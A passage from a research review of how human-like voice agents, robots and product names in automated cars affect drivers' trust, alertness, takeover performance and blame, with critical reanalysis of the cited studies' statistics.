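- Häuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, compared an avatar of a chauffeur with a display of the car's surroundings in miniature. Trust in the car with the chauffeur did not differ significantly from the baseline, and the miniature world raised trust most.
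- *Anthropomorphism*, a study from Chalmers University of Technology, compared a baseline interface with a caricature and a human one in a real vehicle. Trust did not differ significantly. There were only ten participants, so even if each of them tried all three interfaces, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect.
- *Autonomous driving with an agent* (2019) had twelve drivers compare a voice that gave information, a robot that gave the same kind of information and a robot that chatted. According to Dong and colleagues, who used the same robot and simulator, some drivers liked the robot most and others liked it least.

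The miniature world result is the most useful of these for designers, because a picture of the surroundings shows people whether the car has detected a van, while a chauffeur's face only suggests that it has.

Hardin cites two more favourable papers, *To please in a pod* (2019), by Large and colleagues, and *Anthropomorphic design and self-reported behavioral trust* (2023), by Lawson-Guidigbe and colleagues, for the view that human-like agents can improve trust, enjoyment and the sense of control. Large and colleagues call their agent an "agent-interlocutor", meaning a conversation partner, so its benefits can't be put down to looks. The gain in perceived control seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but their participants were driving and had control to lose. A passenger in a self-driving pod has very little control, and an agent that takes requests may give some back.

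On appearance, Hardin cites a second 2023 paper by Lawson-Guidigbe and colleagues (a survey about virtual agents in self-driving cars) and a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. In both, agents that looked more human earned more trust than other agents. A face may also work best when it resembles the user's own. APS's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars* describes a 2015 experiment by Verberne and colleagues on a virtual driver that looked, acted and thought like the participant. Like Iris, this character combined several cues, and people might well trust a driver that shared their goals, whatever its face.

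### How consistent the effect on trust is

Pooled results suggest that human-like cues raise trust on average. The meta-analysis of 78 robot studies, with about 6,000 people, found a medium-sized effect. A second meta-analysis that *Talking body* cites covers robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. It also found a positive effect, across 108 samples and about 11,000 people.

Neither average is much help in estimating the effect of a particular cue in a particular car. In the in-car experiments, adding speech raised trust fairly consistently, but the speech usually also gave extra information. Faces and bodies raised trust in some studies and made no clear difference in others. A customer who trusts a chatbot about a refund is also in a different position from a driver who must watch the road, and a pooled estimate doesn't show how the effect differs between them.

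Part of the inconsistency comes from the research methods. Ban and Jeon (2025), in *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents*, reviewed studies of human-like agents in cars and noted discrepancies in how researchers define human-likeness, build it into agents and assess it. Lee and Jeon (2022), in *A systematic review of functions and design features of in-vehicle agents*, needed a scheme of categories, variables and levels to organise 61 articles on the subject.

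Whether an experiment counts as a test of human-likeness can depend on whether a reviewer defines human-likeness by the design or by participants' ratings. Dong and colleagues added a humanoid robot to a voice, which most people would call a more human-like design. Participants rated the female voice at 3.87 for human-likeness without the robot and 3.38 with it, and overall the robot made no significant difference. A reviewer who goes by the design would count this as a test of more human-likeness against less, while one who goes by the ratings would say that the manipulation had failed and might leave the study out.

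In a pre-test by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the full figures as more human-like than the heads by about 1.9 points out of seven, but in the main experiment the gap was only 0.6. The study partly aimed to test whether people trust a more human-like agent more, so this weak contrast makes the absence of an overall effect less informative.

Trust scales vary just as much. Cheng and colleagues asked whether an information system was credible, accurate and trustworthy. Cohn and colleagues asked for an overall rating of trustworthiness and, separately, whether the system was unbiased, honest, knowledgeable and acting in the user's interest. A person could reasonably call a car honest and still think it brakes too late. *Talking body* also cites a study of personal assistants in which human-likeness affected trust only indirectly, by making the assistant more attractive, socially or for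 the task. So a cue can raise a trust score by improving someone's mood, their opinion of the agent or their opinion of the driving, but only a better opinion of the driving would give them a reason to stop checking the road.

### Behaviour and questionnaires

Dong and colleagues came closest to recording whether people checked the driving, because their participants wore eye-tracking glasses. The robot did not significantly change how long people looked away from the road, mirrors and instruments (p = .53), and looking at the robot made up about 1% of that time. Neither the gender of the robot's voice nor the participant's own gender significantly affected gaze. Most people kept watching the road and mirrors even though the researchers had told them they could do other things. But a voice spoke in all four versions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have watched the road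 more in a silent car.

Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in how far participants strayed from the centre of the lane. This measure concerns distraction, since it shows how well people drive while talking to an agent. Forster and colleagues' reaction times are closer to the supervisor's job because they concern the change from automated to manual driving. The "behavioral trust" measure in the name-and-emotion experiment is also meant to go beyond stated attitudes, but the term is broad enough that Waytz and colleagues used it for heart rate and startle.

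The other in-car evidence consists mainly of ratings. Ruijten and colleagues asked people about trust, intelligence, human-likeness and liking, and the politeness experiments asked how acceptable the car's instructions were. Wallbridge and colleagues collected ratings of trust and blame after a video. Lawson-Guidigbe and colleagues asked about behaviour, but participants reported their own (the paper's title uses the phrase "self-reported behavioral trust").

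Hardin cites Ban and Jeon's review for a stronger claim, that human-like agents increase drivers' over-reliance on automated features. If that is right, it is the most important finding in this literature for anyone designing a supervised car. But a rise in stated trust would not be enough to support it, because people can say they trust something more without relying on it more. Cheng and colleagues mention an experiment by Kulms and Kopp, outside driving, in which people reported more trust in a more human-like adviser but were no more likely to take its advice.

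A 2016 experiment by Hock and others measured how long drivers left a semi-automated car in control. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, spoken feedback led drivers to keep the automation on for longer, whether or not a visual co-driver appeared with it. This evidence about reliance suggests that the voice, or the information it gave, mattered more than the face.

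## Talking agents and the driver's readiness to take over

A driver who leaves the automation on longer may still be watching the road. To learn whether a human-like voice makes drivers less watchful, researchers have to record what people do while the car drives and when it hands back control. Several teams have done this since 2021, mostly with Level 3 cars.

A talking agent could make a driver more or less ready to take over. Automated driving on a quiet road gives people so little to do that they become drowsy, which researchers call passive fatigue. According to Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory (2002), attention shrinks when a task demands little of it, so a conversation might keep more attention available for an emergency. A voice can also tell the driver where to look. But a driver who hears a steady commentary may rely on it instead of watching the road,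 and one enjoying a chat may miss what is happening outside.

### A voice assistant on a dull road

*Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 24 drivers each did two half-hour drives in a simulator at the University of Nottingham. The simulated Level 3 car drove itself for about 25 minutes of each drive, along a deliberately monotonous road. A voice assistant talked to each driver on only one of the drives, and the order varied between drivers. The researchers told the drivers they might have to take over but should otherwise relax.

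An experimenter played the assistant's recorded lines to fit the conversation. The assistant raised a new topic at least every three minutes, and most exchanges lasted 30 to 60 seconds. It offered music and calendar reminders, but talked mainly about the road, including speed limits, a service station and a pedestrian crossing ahead. It started no conversations in the minute before the takeover request. The request was a spoken message and three beeps, given shortly before roadworks.

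Drivers were more alert with the assistant. On a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy), they rated themselves at 5.5 just before the request to take over, compared with 6.8 without it. Six drivers briefly nodded off on drives without the assistant and none on drives with it, and the request startled those six. If the assistant made no difference, all six cases would fall on the same type of drive only about 3% of the time. The sleepiness ratings are less reliable because drivers gave them from memory at the end of each drive.

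In the minute that the researchers analysed, drivers also glanced at the road ahead more often with the assistant (about 18 times, compared with 14 without it), and they looked more often at roadside objects and traffic lights. Without the assistant, they spent longer looking in the rear-view mirror, where there was nothing they needed to see. Three drivers said they had been watching simulated objects disappear into the distance.

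These glances are evidence about whether drivers question the driving, but not all of them came before the takeover. The minute ended at a red light about 195 metres after the takeover request began. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers that distance in about 11 seconds, so some of the extra glances may have been part of the takeover itself.

The researchers also placed many of the assistant's remarks near road signs so that drivers could confirm them, and they suggest that some of the looking may reflect a lack of trust. When another vehicle moved into the lane, the assistant said it was too close and asked the driver whether to slow down, even though the car had kept a safe gap. A voice that asks for a second opinion might well make people more watchful, but that doesn't show how a confident voice would affect them.

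### What the 39% measures

According to the paper's abstract, the assistant "increased the likelihood of making a timely takeover by 39%". The model behind this figure actually estimates how long drivers took. Mahajan and colleagues timed how soon each driver had hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road, and counted the slowest of the three as the takeover time. They then fitted a parametric duration model, in which the logarithm of the takeover time T is a weighted sum of explanatory variables plus a random term:

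ln T = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each variable therefore multiplies the time by a constant. For the assistant, β was −0.5, and e^−0.5 is about 0.61, so drivers with the assistant needed an estimated 39% less time than drivers without it, if all the other variables were equal. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 59% less.

The assistant's effect on the likelihood that a driver is ready depends on the deadline. The model uses a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 4.1. If half of the drivers without an assistant are ready within four seconds, the model implies that the assistant would raise the share ready within three seconds from about 19% to 80%, but the share ready within six seconds only from 97% to nearly 100%.

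The average times show little sign of such a large effect. Mahajan and colleagues published these times in an earlier version of the paper, submitted to a conference in 2020.

| Action after the request | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 3.2 s | 2.7 s |
| Feet on the pedals | 2.1 s | 2.8 s |
| First glance at the road ahead | 2.9 s | 3.0 s |

Drivers with the assistant got to the wheel faster but to the pedals more slowly, and both differences were borderline significant. A driver's takeover time is the time of their slowest action, so the average takeover time with the assistant must be at least 3.0 seconds. A raw reduction of 39% would then require an average of at least 4.9 seconds without the assistant, but no single action averaged more than 3.2 seconds. The average takeover time could be that high if different drivers were slow at different actions,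 but the model's adjustments for other variables probably account for much of the 39%.

Those adjustments are fragile. The model has ten explanatory variables for only 24 drivers, and four of those variables describe where the drivers looked. The assistant may have changed where they looked, so adjusting for those variables can remove part of its effect. The conference version used a different set of variables, and its estimate was a 31% reduction. The study is therefore better evidence that the assistant kept drivers awake than that it made them take over much sooner.

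### Conversational speech and a robot

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational Voice Agents are Preferred and Lead to Better Driving Performance*, compared four talking agents at Virginia Tech. Twenty-four drivers aged 19 to 33 each took four drives of about seven minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. The agent was either a voice alone or a small humanoid robot, and it spoke either informatively ("Red light ahead") or conversationally ("We are waiting for the signal to turn green").

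Each drive included four requests to take over, for roadworks, fog, a tunnel and a jaywalking pedestrian. Both styles used the same wording for these requests, such as "Take over immediately. Fog ahead." Drivers had 4.5 seconds before they reached the problem.

| Agent | Average trust rating | Drivers who ranked it first | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative voice | 5.14 | 6 | 1.46 s |
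| Conversational voice | 5.00 | 11 | 1.40 s |
| Informative robot | 5.36 | 1 | 1.42 s |
| Conversational robot | 5.21 | 6 | 1.42 s |

Drivers trusted the robot more than the voice alone. They also rated its responses as more accurate, although both gave the same information. But 17 of the 24 drivers ranked one of the voice-only agents first, and several complained that the robot was distracting. Glances at distractions (the robot or a personal device) made up 12% of fixations with the robot and 7% without it. Drivers spent about 290 seconds on distractions in both cases. That is over two-thirds of a seven-minute drive, which is hard to reconcile with those small shares of fixations, so the eye-tracking results need some caution.

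Takeover times did not differ significantly, as expected with identical requests. Conversational speech improved takeover quality, meaning how slowly and smoothly people drove once they had control. At the roadworks, drivers with the conversational voice drove more slowly than those with the informative voice, but speech style made no such difference with the robot. Conversational speech was also associated with less variation in lane position at the roadworks. In the other three situations, it was associated with gentler sideways acceleration, but not with lower speed or a steadier lane position.

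The significant lane-position result is doubtful because it comes from the roadworks, where drivers had to change lanes and their position was supposed to vary. Wang and colleagues say in their methods that they excluded the roadworks from this measure for that reason.

*Pairing in-vehicle intelligent agents with different levels of automation* (2024) covers three simulator experiments with 73 participants. Conversational speech was associated with steadier lateral control at lower levels of automation. Drivers became more visually distracted as the level of automation rose.

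Steadier steering did not mean that drivers knew more about the road. Wang and colleagues paused each drive twice and asked drivers what was around them, what it meant and what would happen next. Drivers scored lower with conversational agents than with informative ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that drivers felt comfortable with the conversational agents and relied on them to report anything important. If so, this is the complacency that critics of human-like cars worry about.

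However, trust doesn't explain the pattern. Conversational speech lowered drivers' awareness without raising their trust, and the robot raised both. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers watched more carefully to make up for the robot's distractions.

### Agents that can hold a conversation

Researchers have since tested agents that use large language models and can answer unscripted remarks. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, took 40 people around a closed track in a real Level 3 prototype. The agent, which ran on GPT-4 and called itself Zoe, spoke to 25 of them. The other 15 had no agent during the drive. After half an hour of more varied driving, everyone rode through repetitive three-minute laps. On the sixth lap, Zoe started a two-minute conversation, asking what the driver could see and whether there was any wildlife near the track.

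Sleepiness ratings on the nine-point scale fell after the conversation (p = .002). People without an agent ended up sleepier than they started. The two groups differed significantly only at the last rating (p = .028), about a minute after Zoe stopped talking. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasted, and Mahajan and colleagues expected the effects of their own assistant to be temporary.

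In the video recordings, people looked around more when Zoe prompted them, and fidgeted less during and after the conversation. But the researchers noted the kinds of behaviour without counting them, and did not track eye movements. The drive ended with a takeover request, but the paper's analysis excludes the takeover. So the experiment gives evidence about alertness, a little about checking and none about takeover performance. The interviews suggest that the benefit also depends on the driver's state, since some people who were already alert because they distrusted the car found the agent distracting.

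Cockram and colleagues describe the Nottingham drivers as 39% more likely to complete a successful takeover. This description repeats the abstract's wording and presents a time saving as a higher chance of success.

Bond and colleagues studied manual driving in a simulator. Forty people, whose average age was 24, each drove with no agent, with a scripted agent and with an agent based on ChatGPT. The drives included hazards such as a jaywalking child and a car that braked suddenly. Both agents used the same voice and made the same sympathetic remarks after each hazard, but drivers could also talk freely with the ChatGPT agent.

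With the ChatGPT agent, people varied their acceleration and lane position less than in the other two conditions. They also rated it higher than the scripted agent for competence and affective trust. This is some evidence that people can trust a more capable conversation partner more without driving worse. But the drivers had to steer and brake throughout, so nobody could become complacent about automation. Steady driving also doesn't show that people noticed hazards sooner, and the agent's scripted remarks came too late to warn them.

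### Content, timing and style

A voice assistant differs from silence in several ways at once. The Nottingham assistant sounded human, but it also gave information, asked questions and broke up a long, dull drive. People may have looked for the traffic lights because the assistant had told them about the crossing, and they may have stayed awake because it said something new at least every three minutes or so. Neither explanation requires drivers to think the assistant has a mind.

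Other experiments suggest that giving the driver an activity matters more than making the agent human-like. In a 2019 driving-simulator study by Bier and others, which Cockram and colleagues summarise, a trivia game and a co-driver each delayed fatigue. A voice assistant may therefore work largely because it gives the driver something to do. A human voice alone is also not enough to help. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Saxby and others in which an experimenter phoned drivers to talk about traffic collisions. The calls distressed the drivers and worsened their driving after they took over.

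Zoe's effect could likewise come from its questions about the surroundings, or just from two minutes of talk after a long silence. Cockram and colleagues acknowledge that Zoe's gendered name may also have influenced people, but they did not test another name.

Wang and colleagues isolated style better, because all their agents spoke, but the two styles also differed in content. "Red light ahead" gives the driver something to look for, whereas "We are waiting for the signal to turn green" describes what the car is already doing. The conversational lines were also longer, averaging about 2.0 seconds compared with 1.1. Either difference could have lowered awareness even if friendliness and the word "we" had no effect. Style also did not significantly change ratings of the agent's warmth or competence, so it isn't clear that the conversational agent seemed much more human.

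The smoother takeovers have another possible explanation. Drivers described the informative agents as commanding or impolite, and Wang and colleagues suggest that irritation made people drive faster. If so, takeovers were smoother with the conversational voice because it annoyed drivers less, not because it prepared them better.

The length of the drives may explain why speech seemed to help attention in Nottingham but conversational speech lowered awareness at Virginia Tech. In Nottingham, drowsy people on a 25-minute automated drive had a lot to gain from being woken up. The Virginia Tech drives packed eight events into seven minutes, and the researchers had shortened the warning time to prevent boredom. Drivers there needed less stimulation, so any reassuring effect from the speech would have been easier to see. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both drive length and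 speech style.

To isolate the effect of human-likeness, researchers would have to give every group the same words at the same moments. They could vary only whether the voice sounds natural or mechanical, or whether the agent has a name, and record where drivers look.

### Requests and unannounced errors

In both the Nottingham and Virginia Tech experiments, drivers took over because the car asked them to, and at Virginia Tech it also told them what the problem was. Someone who has stopped paying attention can still respond quickly to "Take over immediately."

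Suppose the car has stopped behind a parked van and starts to pull out in front of an oncoming cyclist it has not detected. It issues no takeover request, so the driver has to be looking, realise that the car is wrong and brake. Missing the error may be complacency at Level 2, but at Level 3 the driver may legitimately be reading.

A talking agent could make it easier for drivers to take over when the car asks them to, but harder for them to notice errors it doesn't announce. If the agent mentions every crossing and red light, drivers have reason to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent, which is a form of automation bias. An agent that gets its information from the car's sensors will not mention hazards the car has missed. The agents at Virginia Tech were always accurate, so drivers never had to cope with this kind of silence. People can also miss unannounced failures when there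 is no agent, so a test would need to include a car without one for comparison.

The best available evidence on how drivers would handle errors the car doesn't warn them about is how attentive they were before any takeover request, and it is mixed. Drivers in the Nottingham study glanced at the road more when they had an assistant, but drivers in the Virginia Tech study knew less about their surroundings when the agent was conversational. Neither result shows whether drivers would have intervened if the car had made an error without warning.

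Cockram and colleagues recorded one unprompted takeover. A driver in the group without an agent briefly took control on the test track to avoid wildlife beside the road, then went back to looking tired and relaxed. A single case can't show that silence makes people more watchful. Researchers would need to count unprompted takeovers to test that.

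## When the agent argues, explains or makes a mistake

In *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving* (2016), Hock, Kraus and colleagues put people behind a slow vehicle and tested whether their own car could talk them out of overtaking. This experiment did count unprompted takeovers, though drivers took over mainly out of boredom and for money. Later studies gave drivers an agent that made mistakes, or showed people a car that gave wrong explanations for its driving. These studies are the closest evidence on whether people question a human-like car, although some recorded only what people said they would do.

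### Talking a driver out of overtaking

Thirty-eight people, with an average age of 24, wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a simulated automated car on a foggy two-lane road. Their car caught up with one travelling at 60 km/h and stayed behind it. They could switch off the automation and overtake at any time, and the researchers encouraged this by paying them one euro per kilometre. Over the four-minute drive, a driver who never overtook earned €6 and one who overtook at the first chance earned €9. Anyone who crashed or broke the speed limit received only the minimum.

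As the fog lifted, drivers could see 200 metres for the first two minutes, then 500, 800 and finally 1,100 metres. Hock and colleagues told them that the car's sensors had the same range, and calculated that overtaking safely required about 635 metres.

One group drove in silence. Another heard a synthetic voice explain five times why the car was staying where it was, beginning with "The fog is too dense, therefore the automation will not overtake the car." The remaining group heard the same voice and also had a virtual co-driver in the passenger seat, a projected human figure that gestured. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of drivers:

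| When the driver overtook | Silence | Voice | Voice and co-driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of 200 m | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Visibility of 500 m | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Visibility of 800 m or more | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Never | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Average time before switching off the automation | 69 s | 155 s | 136 s |

Almost everyone in the silent group overtook when it was most dangerous, compared with 10 of the 26 people who heard the voice. Both groups that heard the voice kept the automation on significantly longer than the silent group did.

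Drivers who saw the co-driver switched off the automation slightly sooner than those who only heard the voice, but the difference was not significant. Eleven people found the co-driver uncanny and seven found it distracting, partly because the headset's narrow view forced them to turn their heads to see it. A more likeable co-driver might have worked better, and the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

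It's harder to say whether the voice mattered, because no driver was given the same explanations in writing. The voice had some human-like touches. It introduced itself at the start, and its last message switched from "the automation" to "I". But it also gave drivers a reason they could check by looking through the windscreen.

Average trust was almost identical in the three groups, between 5.2 and 5.3 out of 7, so the voice changed what drivers did without changing how much they said they trusted the car. A spoken reason seems to have reduced overrides directly, which doesn't fit the idea that human-likeness reduces questioning by raising trust.

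In thick fog, this persuasion made the drive safer. But the voice kept advising against overtaking after the fog had cleared. With visibility at 1,100 metres, it still warned of "a certain risk potential", and five of the drivers who heard it never overtook. They may have accepted a poor reason as readily as a good one. They may also have thought overtaking wasn't worth the trouble, because it would have earned them less than another euro once they could see 800 metres.

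### Agents with a record of errors

The car in the fog always gave roughly correct information. Two 2023 experiments at Virginia Tech tested humanoid robots that sometimes gave wrong information. Taylor, Wang and Jeon's *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports an experiment with 30 drivers, and *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* reports a similar one with 48. Both used a simulated Level 3 car, and drivers could refuse the robot's requests to take over. The unreliable robot got one in three details wrong. The errors were in what the robot said, not in how the car drove. In the larger experiment, for example, it announced heavy rain when there was fog, and a large animal when a pedestrian was walking into the street.

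Taylor and colleagues also varied transparency, meaning how much the robot explained. On the first drive, it told drivers what was happening and why. On the second, it told them only what was happening, and they could ask for the reason by saying "more information". Half of the drivers had an accurate robot on both drives, and half had an unreliable one.

Drivers refused only 9 of 240 takeover requests. Those with the inaccurate robot complied less often than those with the accurate one on the second drive (p = .035), but the difference was not significant on the first. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanations led drivers to trust an inaccurate robot as much as an accurate one. If so, explanations can discourage people from questioning an agent even when they are partly false.

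However, nine refusals are very few to draw conclusions from. Every driver also had the fully explaining robot first, so by the second drive, people with the unreliable robot had already heard its errors for a whole drive. That could have made them more sceptical regardless of what the robot explained.

A driver who ignores a robot agent's "please take over" in fog distrusts the agent but still relies on the driving system. A study that counts such refusals therefore can't treat them as a sign that people supervise the driving more closely.

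Requests for more information are easier to interpret. Nine of the 30 drivers never made one, and only three asked about more than four events. Drivers with the unreliable robot did not ask significantly more often than the others, though this comparison may be unreliable because the published test statistics don't match their p-values. Few drivers in either group seem to have been keen to ask for reasons.

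Drivers with the unreliable robot also took longer to take over, averaging 2.45 seconds compared with 1.54 seconds (p = .037). Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers searched the road for confirmation before acting. That would be a real check, but the researchers did not track eye movements. It would also delay the takeover, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 13 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

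The larger experiment found no such delay. Takeover time averaged 3.52 seconds with both the accurate and the unreliable robot. Drivers rated the unreliable robot as less intelligent (3.41 compared with 3.78, p = .03), but their overall trust in the automation did not differ significantly. They were also no more aware of their surroundings when the robot was unreliable, scoring about 65% on questions about the scene in both cases. Compliance did not differ significantly either, but the average with the accurate robot was 3.2 takeovers per drive, which is hard to interpret because the paper describes only three requests.

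Mood seemed to matter more for awareness than errors did. Before driving, participants wrote about a happy memory, an angry memory, or what they had done the day before. The happy group scored 52% on the questions about the scene, compared with just over 70% in the other two groups. However, the writing task did not significantly raise people's happiness, so it isn't clear that happiness caused the difference or that designers of cheerful agents should be concerned.

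Neither experiment can show whether an agent's record matters more than its manner, because every driver had a humanoid robot. Ewart de Visser and colleagues compared the two directly in *Almost Human* (2016), although the task was not driving. Participants tried to work out number patterns using advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers declined less, especially under greater uncertainty, an effect the researchers call trust resilience.

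Resilient trust is useful if an agent makes one harmless mistake. In this experiment the advice kept getting worse, so people who kept trusting it trusted it too much. If a human-like voice has the same effect in a Level 2 car, a driver could need more bad experiences before they start checking the driving again. But a wrong number does little harm, while a driver who nearly hits a cyclist may lose trust at once, however pleasant the voice is.

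### Apologies and other repairs

De Visser and colleagues also found that the differences between the advisers largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might. So what an agent says after an error could matter as much as how human it seems beforehand.

Research on robots is mixed on what the agent should say. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found none was consistently best. Esterwood and Robert tested the same four strategies with a robot that made repeated mistakes, and none fully restored trust. In another experiment, explanations worked best when the robot blamed outside causes for its failure and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. This is worrying if people are meant to supervise the robot, because an excuse that restores trust can hide a fault they should watch for.

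Timing affected behaviour as well as ratings. *When Robots Say No* also describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it had tried to repair trust after a violation than when it did so during one. A well-timed message could in principle get people to follow a robot that has just proved unreliable.

*But You Shouldn't Blame Me* (Zhang and Kyong Lee, 2025) compared how 330 American and 368 South Korean participants responded to a robot's failures. After failing, the robot apologised and accepted responsibility, apologised but blamed something else, denied the failure, or attempted no repair. Failures affected the Korean participants more negatively, but the repairs generally worked similarly in both countries. The main exception was after what the researchers call syntax failures, when Koreans responded significantly better to an apology that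 accepted responsibility than to a denial.

These robots did not drive anyone, but a 2025 study by Lan and colleagues, which Hardin cites, compared how people in different cultures respond to in-vehicle agents' strategies for repairing trust. Restored trust is the wrong measure of success for a supervised car, because an apology without a correction to the fault leaves the driver just as likely to meet the same error again. An apology that comes with a correction may justify renewed trust.

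### A wrong explanation for correct driving

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024, presented at the CHI conference in 2025) tested what happens when a car drives correctly but wrongly explains what it is doing. The 232 participants watched short simulated videos of a car dealing with hazards such as pedestrians, roadworks and erratic drivers, with explanations given by a synthetic voice and a dashboard display.

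Each participant saw nine situations three times each, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation gave the correct action and reason. Another gave the correct action but the wrong reason, a cyclist crossing. The worst got both wrong and described the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

| Rating | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
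|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences were highly significant. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving, since the driving had not changed. But it can make sense to judge the driving by the explanations, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have a perception problem that will matter at the next junction. That doesn't hold if the voice belongs to an assistant with no access to the reasons for the car's actions, because then the mistake is only in the explanation.

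People also had less confidence in the driving when acting on the false description would have caused an accident than when it would have been harmless. But the potential for an accident did not significantly change whether they would take control. They were generally less willing to rely on the car in situations they considered dangerous, but more willing in situations they considered difficult to drive.

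These results are preferences people stated after watching a video, and nobody actually took over. Showing the same clip three times with different explanations also made the errors easy to spot and probably made the purpose of the study obvious. Most participants said they would have taken control even after an accurate explanation. The study had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations made people more or less inclined to take control.

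Kaufman and colleagues also cite work by Cabitza and others in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system anyway. Most adults can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, which may be why errors in explanations of driving raised doubts so readily. But a Level 2 driver who is answering a message instead of watching the road won't notice that the car has described the wrong road user, and may find the explanation reassuring.

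A car can also raise doubts by not explaining its driving. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in an automated car that slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street. A school hidden behind trees then comes into view. In a separate scenario, another vehicle cuts in on a motorway. At each stage, participants chose what they would do, from leaving the car alone to taking over.

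Their trust was fairly stable across the two scenarios (r = .58), but how much control they would leave to the car in one scenario did not predict their choice in the other (r = −.002). People who trusted the car more tended to leave it more control overall, though the situation also mattered a great deal. These correlations are preliminary and come from imagined drives. One participant who had taken over said 20 km/h was "too slow", which was a complaint about the speed rather than a suspicion that the car had missed something.

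### Blame after a crash

After a crash, people can question the driving only by deciding who was at fault. Participants blamed Iris less than the plain automated car, but another driver had clearly caused the crash. A crash that the car might have prevented would be a harder test of whether people blame Iris less.

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared people's reactions to the same accidents with an automated car or a human driver. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the automated car more and trusted it less. In the sixth, the pattern sharply reversed, and a follow-up experiment linked the reversal to how well a human driver could have foreseen the incident. The paper concludes that people assign blame according to stereotypes of what humans and machines can do.

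This could work against a car like Iris, because the better a car seems at anticipating events, the harder it is to excuse when it fails to anticipate one. But this study did not test human-like cues in its accidents, so applying its conclusion to named or talking cars is speculative.

*From Cute to Incompetent* (Messer, Pape and colleagues) varied a human-like cue, the "face" formed by a car's headlights and grille. Large headlights and a small grille gave the car a baby face. Participants read a newspaper report of a collision that slightly injured a cyclist, saw a picture of the car, and rated how responsible the car was from 1 to 7. They also read that the car was either Level 3 or Level 5.

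In the second of the paper's three experiments, with 146 people, a baby face reduced blame at both Level 3 and Level 5, contrary to the paper's claim that it increases blame at Level 5. The baby-faced Level 5 car scored 6.00 for responsibility. The average for both Level 5 cars was 6.37, so the ordinary-looking one must have scored higher than that. If the groups were about equal in size, the baby face lowered blame by roughly 2.2 points at Level 3 and 0.7 at Level 5.

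The first experiment, with 262 people, is also weaker evidence against the baby face than the paper suggests. The baby face was associated with 0.75 points less blame, and full automation shifted that effect by 0.95 points in the other direction. If both figures come from the same model, the baby-faced Level 5 car received only about 0.2 points more blame than the ordinary one.

The third experiment, with 258 people, suggests why the protection might fade. At Level 5, people rated the baby-faced car as less able, and those who rated a car as less able blamed it more. At Level 3, the baby face made the car seem more benevolent, but benevolence did not predict blame. The paper seems to list its sample questions for ability under benevolence and vice versa, so there is some doubt about which quality mattered.

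On this evidence, human-likeness protects a car from blame most when someone else could be at fault, such as the other driver in the Iris crash or the person expected to take over at Level 3. It probably invites more criticism when it leads users to expect an ability that the car visibly lacks, for example when an agent confidently describes the wrong hazard. No experiment has yet compared a named, talking car with a plain one after both make the same obvious driving mistake.

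## Product names that promise self-driving

A product name such as "Full Self-Driving" can change what drivers expect of a car without making it seem human. Research on such claims is closer to everyday driving than the Iris experiment was. In two American experiments, researchers gave people either an ambitious or a modest description of a Level 2 system, then recorded what the drivers did with their hands while using it on public roads. The recordings are evidence about how much they relied on the system. Both experiments also tested how quickly drivers took over, which provides a little evidence about whether they questioned the driving.

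### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) presented one driving system under two names. They used a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise and covered its logos. Half of the 90 participants learned about the system as "AutonoDrive" and half as "DriveAssist", from a printed guide, a video or an on-road demonstration. The participants had an average age of 47 and had never driven a Level 2 car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, published the experiment, and a journal version followed in 2024.

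Both sets of materials included the same safety information, and neither included anything false. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. In the DriveAssist guide, her hands rested on her lap near the wheel. The AutonoDrive video's energetic narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher dramatically raised his hands from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

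After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at any time. Their mistakes were about what the car could do. The AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a crash in each of the eight dangerous situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Super Cruise would probably not have done enough to prevent a crash in most of them. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone to talk while using the system.

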